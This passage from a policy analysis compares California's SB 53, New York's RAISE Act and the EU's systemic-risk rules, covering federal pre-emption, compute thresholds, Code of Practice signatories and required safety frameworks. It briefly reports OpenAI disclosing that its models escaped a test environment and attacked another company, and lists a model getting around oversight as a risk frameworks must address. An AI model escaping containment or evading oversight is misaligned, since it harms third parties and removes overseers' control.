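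This kind of pressure takes a lot of work, because a critic who reads only a company's summary of its revisions will miss many of the weakened commitments. Zhu found that companies' own accounts did not clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes, and were more likely to omit weakened commitments than strengthened ones.

New York may leave less room for vagueness. After Hochul proposed to copy California's wording, lawmakers negotiated back measures that went further, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the final text requires safety plans to detail how developers will handle various risks, whereas California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" them. The vague developer in the example would have trouble in New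 York if its framework didn't specify who tests, for how long, or which result blocks a release. But it could fix that by describing a permissive rule in great detail, such as a limit of 60 percentage points, which would make its promise easier to check but no stricter.

Like Ziosi and colleagues, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, expects disclosure to inform later laws. In Winshell's article, he called transparency requirements "evidence-generating policy". Bommasani and colleagues wrote that explicit risk thresholds set by companies in their frameworks "may offer a pathway for industry consensus". If most developers settled on similar thresholds, a legislature could make them compulsory without inventing its own.

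In August 2026, OpenAI urged California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, as well as stronger cybersecurity, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The request came a month after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked another company. It shows that a modest first law can become the starting point for a stricter one. It is weaker support for the idea that SB 53 produces the necessary evidence, because KQED reports that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

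### Could the minimum become the most anyone does?

A legal minimum might also discourage lawmakers and companies from going beyond it. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* quotes an anonymous source on Hochul's proposal to replace RAISE with California's text. The source said a law "always meant to be a floor" would "suddenly become the ceiling", meaning that other states would stop at California's level. So far that has only partly happened. New York dropped its safety limit but kept its shorter reporting deadline, and Illinois added audits.

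Companies might also stop there because, once a compliance team has a list of legal duties, any further precaution has to compete with them for money. A company that writes an extra promise into its framework also takes on the legal risk described above, so it may prefer to make that promise outside the framework or drop it.

Anthropic has left some of its promises out of the document it uses to comply with SB 53. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says that document is the Frontier Compliance Framework, and that the company's older Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary policy that may go beyond what regulators require. The company has therefore not limited itself to the legal minimum. But California would probably find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, because a company's legal duty is to follow the framework it publishes under SB 53. Zhu found,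 however, that Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits from the voluntary policy to the compliance framework.

Researchers could test whether the legal minimum is becoming a maximum by comparing practices that the laws require with practices that they don't, such as a promise to pause development or to give outside testers early access. If developers kept up the required practices after January 2026 but cut the optional ones faster than before, that would suggest such a shift. The evidence would be stronger if developers not covered by the laws did not make the same cuts, or if internal records showed managers citing legal compliance as a reason to do no more.

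Zhu's before-and-after comparison is an initial test of whether the laws pull companies down towards the legal minimum. Among existing commitments that companies materially changed, 78 percent were weakened, removed or moved elsewhere in revisions before 1 January 2026, and 72 percent were in later ones. A strong downward pull should have raised that share. However, the comparison covers only twelve revisions and doesn't separate required practices from optional ones. The abandoned pause promises are more consistent with such a pull, because neither state law requires a developer to make one. But competition could explain their abandonment just as well, and companies were loosening their frameworks before SB 53 took effect. In OpenAI's last revision before that date, Zhu counted 30 commitments that were weakened, removed or moved and only two that were strengthened.

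## The case for one federal standard instead of state laws

Some critics object less to how strict the state laws are than to states writing them. They argue that only Congress can give every American developer the same rule, because each state chooses its own definitions, deadlines and penalties and can change them at any time. A federal statute could end this variation by pre-empting, or overriding, state laws. But supporters of a national standard disagree about what it should require. The White House and much of the technology industry want a light rule, while OpenAI and some senators want binding duties that sometimes go beyond those in California and New York.

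### The patchwork argument

President Trump argued for a single federal standard in his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that state-by-state regulation "by definition creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. He also objected that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders.

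The argument applies even if the laws differ little today, because officials and courts in each state may come to interpret nearly identical wording differently. New York's new office can write further rules, Illinois has added audits, and the changes Newsom recommended in November would alter California's law in another way. A developer with customers nationwide has to follow every state's law and, in practice, meet the strictest version of each duty. Legislators in Sacramento or Albany therefore end up choosing rules that affect voters in Ohio.

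Keith reports that at a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it. He warned that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. These problems are much less serious under SB 53 and RAISE, because the two laws' core definitions match and neither law covers start-ups that build on another company's model. A developer can satisfy both laws' reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one.

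The tech trade group CCIA has estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group's economist attributes to faster AI adoption. The estimate is therefore mostly a growth forecast that depends on CCIA's own assumptions. It also concerns state AI laws in general, and very few of the 131 that CCIA counted as enacted in 2025 regulate frontier developers.

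Duplicated paperwork is a burden, but it is a different problem from the unequal treatment that a common minimum would prevent. If OpenAI and Google both offer their models in California and New York, both must obey both laws, so the differences between the laws create extra work for each company without giving either an advantage. A state law gives one competitor an advantage only if that competitor can stay outside it. The argument against a patchwork of state laws is therefore stronger as a complaint about waste than as one about unfair competition.

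### A light rule or none

The executive order called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the White House repeated the phrase in a March 2026 framework for legislation. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise also wanted pre-emption, but without "heavy regulation from the government", according to the law firm Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. In October, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that a patchwork of state laws would harm companies. It favoured standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose guidance companies usually follow voluntarily.

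Before its recent change of position, OpenAI made a similar case in a letter to Governor Newsom, warning that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". It wanted California to let companies follow federal and global safety guidelines instead.

Events in Utah suggest that the White House objects to more than inconsistency between state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill with California's computing and revenue thresholds that would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it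 died in the Senate.

If the White House had wanted only uniformity, Fiefia's bill should have been among the least objectionable, because it was so close to California's. But the bill also required child protection plans for some chatbots, and the White House may have objected to that part.

### A binding national rule

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress for common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents. The duties would depend on a model's capabilities and apply only to the few well-funded companies that build the most advanced systems.

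Lehane argued for a federal rule on outside assessment because assessors need access to highly sensitive information, and the federal government can set one standard for their qualifications and security. If each state approved its own assessors, a developer might have to share the same secrets with several groups, and each additional group would be another possible source of leaks. That risk makes this a stronger argument for national rules than the general complaint about paperwork.

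Lehane encouraged states to adopt common safeguards that Congress could later write into federal law, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". He did not ask Congress to freeze state law in the meantime. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint as a plan to codify SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's law in federal law. Lehane added that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place". He also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, although the company lobbied against the bill in 2025.

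OpenAI has commercial reasons to prefer one national rule. Lehane endorsed four more California bills by name, including one on AI auditors. He endorsed no particular federal bill, writing only that the company expected to support legislation in Congress that "materially raises the safety bar". OpenAI's response to a federal bill containing a duty it dislikes will be a better test of its position.

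Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own outline on 7 October. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that under her plan, NIST would write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check that developers met federal safeguards before release. Cato welcomed the role for NIST because its guidance is usually voluntary. An audit before release would make the standards much harder to ignore, so Cato and Cantwell may support quite different systems.

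### What the administration did under the executive order

An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress can displace one by statute, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with the Constitution or with valid federal law. The state laws therefore remained enforceable after Trump signed the order, as the law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explained. He could, however, direct federal agencies to challenge them.

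The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department created it in a 9 January memo, according to S&P Global. The order suggested two main grounds for these challenges, which LawAI, a legal research group, describes as existing federal regulation and the "dormant commerce clause". The dormant commerce clause is a doctrine courts draw from the Constitution that limits how far states may burden interstate trade.

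The Commerce Department had until 11 March to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), in the law firm Jenner & Block's May newsletter, reported that the department still had not done so. The delay held up other parts of the order. States on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money, and the Federal Communications Commission would have 90 days from the list's publication to begin considering a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

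Such a standard could directly threaten SB 53 and RAISE, because both rely heavily on disclosure. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* named both statutes among the laws the department's review might affect. S&P Global reports that two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, wrote to the department in February asking it to include RAISE.

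The Justice Department first challenged a state AI law under the order in April, when it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI Act, which prohibited "algorithmic discrimination". The department argued that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended disparities by race and sex but exempted some discrimination that promotes diversity. SB 53 and RAISE contain no comparable rule, so a challenge to either would need different grounds, such as interstate commerce or compelled speech.

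No court ruled on the Colorado claims before the state replaced its Act on 14 May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order had also asked the Federal Trade Commission to address state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". In July the agency proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to pre-empt state law. Publishing a safety framework does not change a model's outputs, so the agency's argument threatens SB 53 and RAISE less than the proposed disclosure standard does.

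### The bills in Congress

Congress has considered several versions of pre-emption but passed none. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would limit state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft's safeguards were too weak.

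Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks from frontier developers. It would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of what SB 53 and RAISE do. States could still protect minors and regulate companies that use AI.

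Senate negotiators considered a stronger bargain. Their draft would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of some unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also override state AI laws. The power to block releases could create a safety limit that California's and New York's laws lack, so critics who find those laws weak might accept losing them in exchange. But the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the tests. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Senator Ted Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

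Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on the same day. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes promises on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so it does not displace any state law.

The November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers, changed the likely form of pre-emption. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline under which the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lawyers call this "floor" pre-emption, while "ceiling" pre-emption also overrides stricter state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him.

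A federal floor would give the country a common minimum but not the single rulebook that CCIA wants, since states could still add duties. It could also be hard to apply. If the federal law required audits but allowed 15 days to report an incident, a state law with a 72-hour deadline and no audits would be stricter on reporting but weaker on audits. Congress would have to say whether courts should compare whole laws or individual duties.

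The bill also needs Republican votes. Lau and colleagues give Democrats 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to end debate. Trump could veto whatever passes, and Democrats don't have the two-thirds majority in either chamber that they would need to override him.

### How the states answer

State lawmakers point out that they have already made their laws largely uniform. New York replaced its original RAISE text with one that closely follows California's, and Fiefia's bill used the same thresholds. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) credited California, New York and Illinois with moving the country toward "a common baseline". But New York gave up its safety limit in the process, so agreement among states can mean losing stricter rules. Copying has also not made the laws identical, since they still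 differ on deadlines and audits.

Both SB 53 and RAISE give way wherever federal law pre-empts them. The states concede little by this, because the Constitution already puts valid federal law above state law, but neither statute prevents Congress from setting a national standard. The obstacle is disagreement in Congress. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that six months after Trump's order, states were regulating AI more than before, though with narrower bills than the ones governors had earlier vetoed.

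Supporters of state laws mainly fear a federal law that blocks state rules and puts little in their place. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the House draft's three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state laws in court. Fiefia, one of the signers, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Yet he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines, the main subject of SB 53 and RAISE, to the federal government. He still plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, which makes sense if state laws are a stopgap until Congress acts.

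At the same panel, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, accepted that a federal law could bring consistency. He wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. The hardest disagreement is therefore over how strict the national rule should be and whether states may exceed it.

### Why the threat of replacement affects spending now

A developer has to comply with today's law even if it expects Congress to replace it, but it can choose how much to invest in compliance. Suppose a company could either spend $10 million now to build testing and record-keeping into its development process, which would meet its duties for five years, or pay consultants $2.5 million a year.

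If the duties last five years, the consultants cost $12.5 million and the permanent system is cheaper. If Congress abolishes the duties after one year and puts nothing in their place, the consultants cost only $2.5 million. With a 40 percent chance of abolition, their expected cost is 0.6 × $12.5 million plus 0.4 × $2.5 million, or $8.5 million, so the company saves money by hiring them. The permanent system is cheaper only if the chance of abolition is below 25 percent.

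The result changes if Congress replaces the state laws with similar duties, because the company can keep using the system it has built. Pre-emption discourages investment only when a developer expects the duties to disappear or change greatly. A developer that expects similar federal duties has good reason to build the permanent system, while one that expects the White House's light standard has reason to hire the consultants. Two competitors with different forecasts could therefore obey the same law today and invest very different amounts in safety.

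Colorado's AI Act shows that this risk is real. The Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, and the law firm Proskauer, in *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), advised employers to prepare for that date while watching the litigation. In May, Colorado replaced the Act with a law that EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements". A company that had followed Proskauer's advice may have paid for work the new law doesn't require. Colorado's own legislature made the change, so a federal promise to preserve state laws would not have protected that spending.

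## Which developers and models each law binds

As long as Congress leaves the state laws in place, the largest American laboratories fall under all three laws. A start-up with a huge model but little revenue has fewer duties, and so does a company that gets good results from less computing power or stays out of the EU market. If these developers can take customers from the largest laboratories, the laws don't set the same minimum for all serious competitors.

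### Size, revenue and designation

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU (systemic-risk rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing test | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | Over $500 million in the preceding calendar year, affiliates included | Same as California | None |
| Power to add a model below the threshold | None | None | Commission can designate it |
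| Territorial link | None stated | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Model placed on the EU market |
| Academic research | No exemption | New York colleges and universities exempt | Models used for research before reaching the market fall outside |
| Open-weight models | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption |
| Models kept for internal use | Covered | Covered if linked to New York | Covered only for some uses |

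The RAISE Act previously defined large developers by computing power, so a start-up could have counted as large because of the size of its training runs, whatever it earned. The March 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

A revenue test based on the previous year is slow to catch a fast-growing company. Suppose a start-up earns $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027. Its heavier duties would begin only on 1 January 2028, even if its model outsells its established rivals' models by mid-2027. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a company could raise billions, spend them on training and remain below the threshold. A laboratory controlled by a large corporation is less able to stay below it, because the corporation's revenue counts too.

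The EU rules have no revenue test, and they start at a much lower level of computing power. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, however large it is. Developers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties even if their models fall below the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they don't bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

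The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept the systemic-risk threshold at 10^25 operations, as the European Commission's *Article 51* page shows. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. It can learn this before training ends, because companies reserve their chips in advance.

A developer can argue that its model should be exempt because it doesn't match the most advanced models. The developer must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission compares the model with the current leaders, so one that has fallen behind has a better chance of exemption. Citing safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage a systemic risk, not as proof that none exists.

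The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the list of factors in Annex XIII of the Act, which begins with the model's number of parameters, training data and computing power. Neither state lets its officials designate models below their thresholds. An unusually dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would stay outside both state laws until the legislatures changed them.

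### Estimating a model's computing power

None of the three laws requires a developer to publish how much computing power it used, so outsiders usually have to estimate it. One of the two methods described in the Commission's guidelines multiplies the number of chips by the training time in seconds, each chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice.

Suppose a company trains a model for 30 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If the chips run at 30 percent of their maximum speed on average, the total is about 7.8 × 10^25 operations. At 40 percent it is just over 10^26, and at 50 percent about 1.3 × 10^26. An outsider who knew everything except this percentage couldn't tell whether the state laws covered the model.

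The other method, which works for many language models, is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training, and then by six. Meta reported that the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below the states'. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its 2024 model V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24. The V3 estimate is rougher because the formula assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token, and V3 uses only some of them.

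Both models are old, and estimates for the leading models of 2026 are less certain because their developers seldom publish the necessary figures. New York's new office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, according to the text from the New York State Senate. The list will help partly, by showing which companies accept that they are covered, but it won't show how much computing power each model took.

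Developers know more about their own models, but the European Commission allows them a 30 percent margin of error. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 operations could have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 11.7 × 10^24, a range that includes the EU's threshold.

The laws also differ in which computing power they count. Many developers train models partly on synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written. The Commission counts the computing power used to generate this text, including any samples the developer discarded, unless the text is publicly accessible. The state laws mention the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not synthetic data. A company that used 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private training data would report 1.1 × 10^26 under the EU rules, but could argue in California that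 its model stayed below the threshold.

The Commission does not count the computing power used to train a "parent" model whose abilities a developer transfers to a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A small model could therefore have many of a very large one's abilities and still fall below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission could designate such a model anyway, but the states would have no way to cover it.

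### Modified and older models

The computation a developer uses to improve its own model counts towards all three thresholds. If a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model in both states.

The rules are less clear when a company modifies another developer's model. Under both state laws, a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that uses 10^24 operations to adapt someone else's frontier model falls far below it, so the company probably isn't a frontier developer, even though the model it offers may still be a frontier model. A court could read the statutes more broadly, because under them a modified model's computing total includes the original training run.

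In the EU, the European Commission generally treats a modifier as the new provider, the Act's word for the responsible developer, if the modification takes more than a third as much computing power as the original training. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 2 × 10^25, so a company that used 1.5 × 10^25 to modify it would stay below the limit. Modifiers benefit when the original developer discloses how much computing power the training took, because if they can't find out or estimate the amount, the limit for a systemic-risk model falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The same modification would then make the company a provider.

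A company that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, assess the model's risks and reduce them. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications in 2025 were large enough to make a company a provider, but it expected the number to grow.

Developers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission regards everything a developer builds on one large initial training run as the same model, and it applies the later date to a model's whole lifecycle. On this reading, a company that released a model in June 2025 could keep improving it and still have until August 2027. A rival that released a similar but newly trained model in September 2025 had to comply from the start, and the Commission has been able to fine it since August 2026.

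California and New York have no such grace period. A large developer's framework must cover all its frontier models, but the developer has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially modified model.

### Foreign, academic, open-weight and internal models

SB 53 doesn't explicitly limit its coverage to developers that are based in California or offer their models there. Morrison Foerster concludes that the law may therefore apply outside the state, though California would struggle to enforce it against a company with no staff or customers there. According to the text from AGORA, the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. A company with defence contracts might use this clause to avoid a duty that its rivals still have.

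The EU rules apply to any model on the EU market, even a free one, and a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. A developer can avoid the rules only by clearly barring others from distributing or using its model in the EU. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the European Commission treats that company as the provider.

New York exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research, along with Empire AI, a research consortium. California has no equivalent exemption. New York's exemption probably has little effect on competition, since very few universities could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations.

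The state laws treat open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the same as other models. Releasing a model's weights counts as deploying it, so the developer of an open-weight frontier model must publish a transparency report. RAISE also covers models "operating" in New York, which might include a foreign model that a New York company has downloaded and runs on its own computers.

The EU exempts many open-source developers from having to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, or appoint a European representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption applies only if the licence lets everyone use, change and share the model without payment, so a licence that allows only non-commercial use does not qualify. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

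The state laws cover more than the EU's when a company uses a model only internally, because they require a large developer's framework to address internal use. The AI Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, the Commission considers an internal model to be on the market if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens job applicants in Paris would therefore probably be covered, but one that only helps researchers design the next model might not be, even if it were the most capable in the world. If the company later released that model, its EU duties would cover the model's whole lifecycle, starting with the initial training run.

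### Four developers compared

The fourth developer appears twice in the table below because its models could fall above or below the EU threshold. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Developer | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US laboratory: 5 × 10^26 operations, $10 billion revenue | All duties | All duties, including a disclosure statement | All systemic-risk duties |
| US start-up: 2 × 10^26 operations, $100 million revenue | Basic transparency report, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Basic transparency report and incident reports | All systemic-risk duties if it offers the model there |
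| European developer: 5 × 10^25 operations | None | None | All systemic-risk duties |
| Foreign open-weight developer: 4 × 10^25 operations | None | None | All systemic-risk duties if it offers the model there |
| Foreign open-weight developer: 5 × 10^24 operations | None | None | Copyright policy and training summary, unless the Commission designates the model |

The start-up is the most awkward case for supporters of the state laws. Its model took twice the threshold amount of computing power and could compete directly with the large laboratory's. But the start-up owes only the basic duties in the table, and neither state can fine it for breaking the transparency and reporting rules. Like the unregulated rival in the earlier two-developer example, the start-up could gain by skipping tests that the large laboratory has promised in its framework, if it sold only in the United States.

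Selling in Europe would largely remove this advantage. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training has good reason to sell there, and its duties under the EU rules don't depend on its revenue. It might release the model in the United States first and use the early sales to build a lead, but it would have to assess and reduce the model's risks before offering it in Europe.

The European developer has no duties under either state law, even if it has millions of American customers, but it must meet every systemic-risk duty under the EU rules. An American company with a model of the same size could avoid those duties by not selling in Europe. If both companies sell there, they have the same duties, so the EU rules favour companies that can do without the European market more than they favour any nationality. If the European developer later used another 6 × 10^25 operations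 to improve its model, both state laws would begin to apply.

The smaller open-weight model is likely to fall outside most of the rules while still attracting customers. Businesses can run it on their own computers without paying the developer, which may matter more to them than a small difference in quality. California's legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or from "behind the frontier" might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A lower threshold would cover more of these models, but also many that pose no serious danger.

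These cases suggest that the three laws together cover the largest laboratories well. Coverage of other developers depends heavily on the EU rules, because the state laws leave out every model trained with less than 10^26 operations and impose few duties on low-revenue developers of models above that threshold.

### Who signed the EU's Code of Practice

Whether a company must obey the EU's rules doesn't depend on whether it has signed the Code of Practice. Signing only changes how a company shows that it complies, and many signatories don't build models powerful enough to pose systemic risk.

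On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. In April 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 28 full signatories. By early September, the Commission listed 21. AI Studio Delta had joined, and eight names were gone, including Lawise, Cyber Institute and Humane Technology. The Commission gave no reason for the changes on the page. None of the eight was a leading model developer, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI were still listed.

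xAI has signed only part of the Code. It announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the chapter on safety and security, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright, and this hadn't changed by September 2026. For severe risks, then, xAI has accepted the same chapter as OpenAI and Anthropic.

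Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's general-purpose AI code (*AI Act*, by the French law firm UGGC Avocats). A year later it joined a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content (*I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*, in the Croatian magazine Bug). That code doesn't deal with catastrophic risks. In September, Meta was still not on the general-purpose code's list of signatories, and neither were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

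The Act still binds companies that refuse to sign the Code. The European Commission expects them to report their measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. These companies may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials know less about how they work. Refusing could therefore mean more paperwork than signing. It might still be worthwhile for a company that objects to a specific measure in the Code, since it can propose another way to meet the same legal duty.

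A company that declined to sign the Code can still do so, because there is no deadline for signing, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU plans to replace the Code with harmonised technical standards. A developer that follows those standards will be legally presumed to comply with the EU's rules, a presumption the Code does not provide.

### Changing the definitions

A fixed threshold gradually stops matching the models lawmakers meant to cover. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. But companies also keep training larger models, so more developers may cross it, including some no longer near the frontier.

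California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions each year to check that they still describe companies with ample resources and the most advanced models. It must consider thresholds used elsewhere, including in international standards, and hear from academics, industry and open-source developers. According to the text in AGORA, it must also consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered, which they often can't do today.

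The department could recommend lowering the computing threshold towards the EU's, or replacing the revenue test with one that counts spending on training. The second change would cover the well-funded start-up. The legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt either change. New York's office can propose changes to RAISE in its annual reports, the first of which is due in 2028. The Commission can change the EU's threshold itself through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law.

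If California lowered its threshold before New York did, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could become a frontier model under California's law but not under New York's.

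## What testing, risk limits and outside checks the laws require

California and New York require a large frontier developer to write down how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, and to follow that plan. The EU requires the developer to test its models regardless of what it has written. This difference matters for a common minimum because a developer that chooses its own tests can also decide what counts as passing them.

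### The ten topics of a state framework

SB 53 (section 22757.12) and RAISE (section 1421) list the same ten topics in the same order. The developer describes its own method for each, and the right-hand column shows what the statutes leave the developer to decide.

| Topic the framework must cover | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| National and international standards and industry best practices | Which ones to follow, and how closely |
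| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Where to set them, and which tests to use |
| Protections based on the test results | Which protections, and how well they must work |
| Review before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company | Who reviews it, and which result blocks the decision |
| Outside assessment of risks and protections | Which outsiders to use, when, and with how much access |
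| Updates to the framework | What triggers one, apart from a yearly review |
| Security of unreleased model weights | What kind of attacker to defend against |
| Critical safety incidents | How to detect them, and who responds |
| Internal governance | Which officers or committees make sure that staff follow the framework |
| Risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight | How to monitor the model, and what to forbid it to do |

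The list does set the topics a framework must cover. The thresholds must concern capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so a company that wrote nothing about biological weapons would struggle to show that its framework was complete. But a company could cover that topic with an easy test and a very high threshold.

A developer can probably also satisfy the entry on outside assessment by explaining that it relies on its own staff. Its transparency report must say how far outside evaluators were involved, but the text that AGORA reproduces doesn't require the developer to use any.

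The entry on standards could one day introduce a risk limit set by an outside body. Large developers must describe how they incorporate national standards, so if NIST published a limit on how much help a model may give with a biological weapon, leaving it out would look odd. Even then, a developer could say that it applies the standard only in part or in a different way.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) graded SB 53 against five principles. It rated the law "vague" on safety, partly because the law doesn't prohibit any deployment, and "partial" on security. SB 53 covers cybersecurity but doesn't specify a threat to defend against or require red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

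Both legislatures came closer to a general duty of safety in their statements of intent. They wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but neither made such care a requirement.

### How a description becomes a duty

The duty to follow a framework can make a test compulsory even though neither statute mentions that test. Suppose a company commits in its framework to testing the defences around its unreleased model weights twice a year. In California, skipping one of those tests would break the law. If the company then announced that it had run the test, it would also break the ban on misleading statements.

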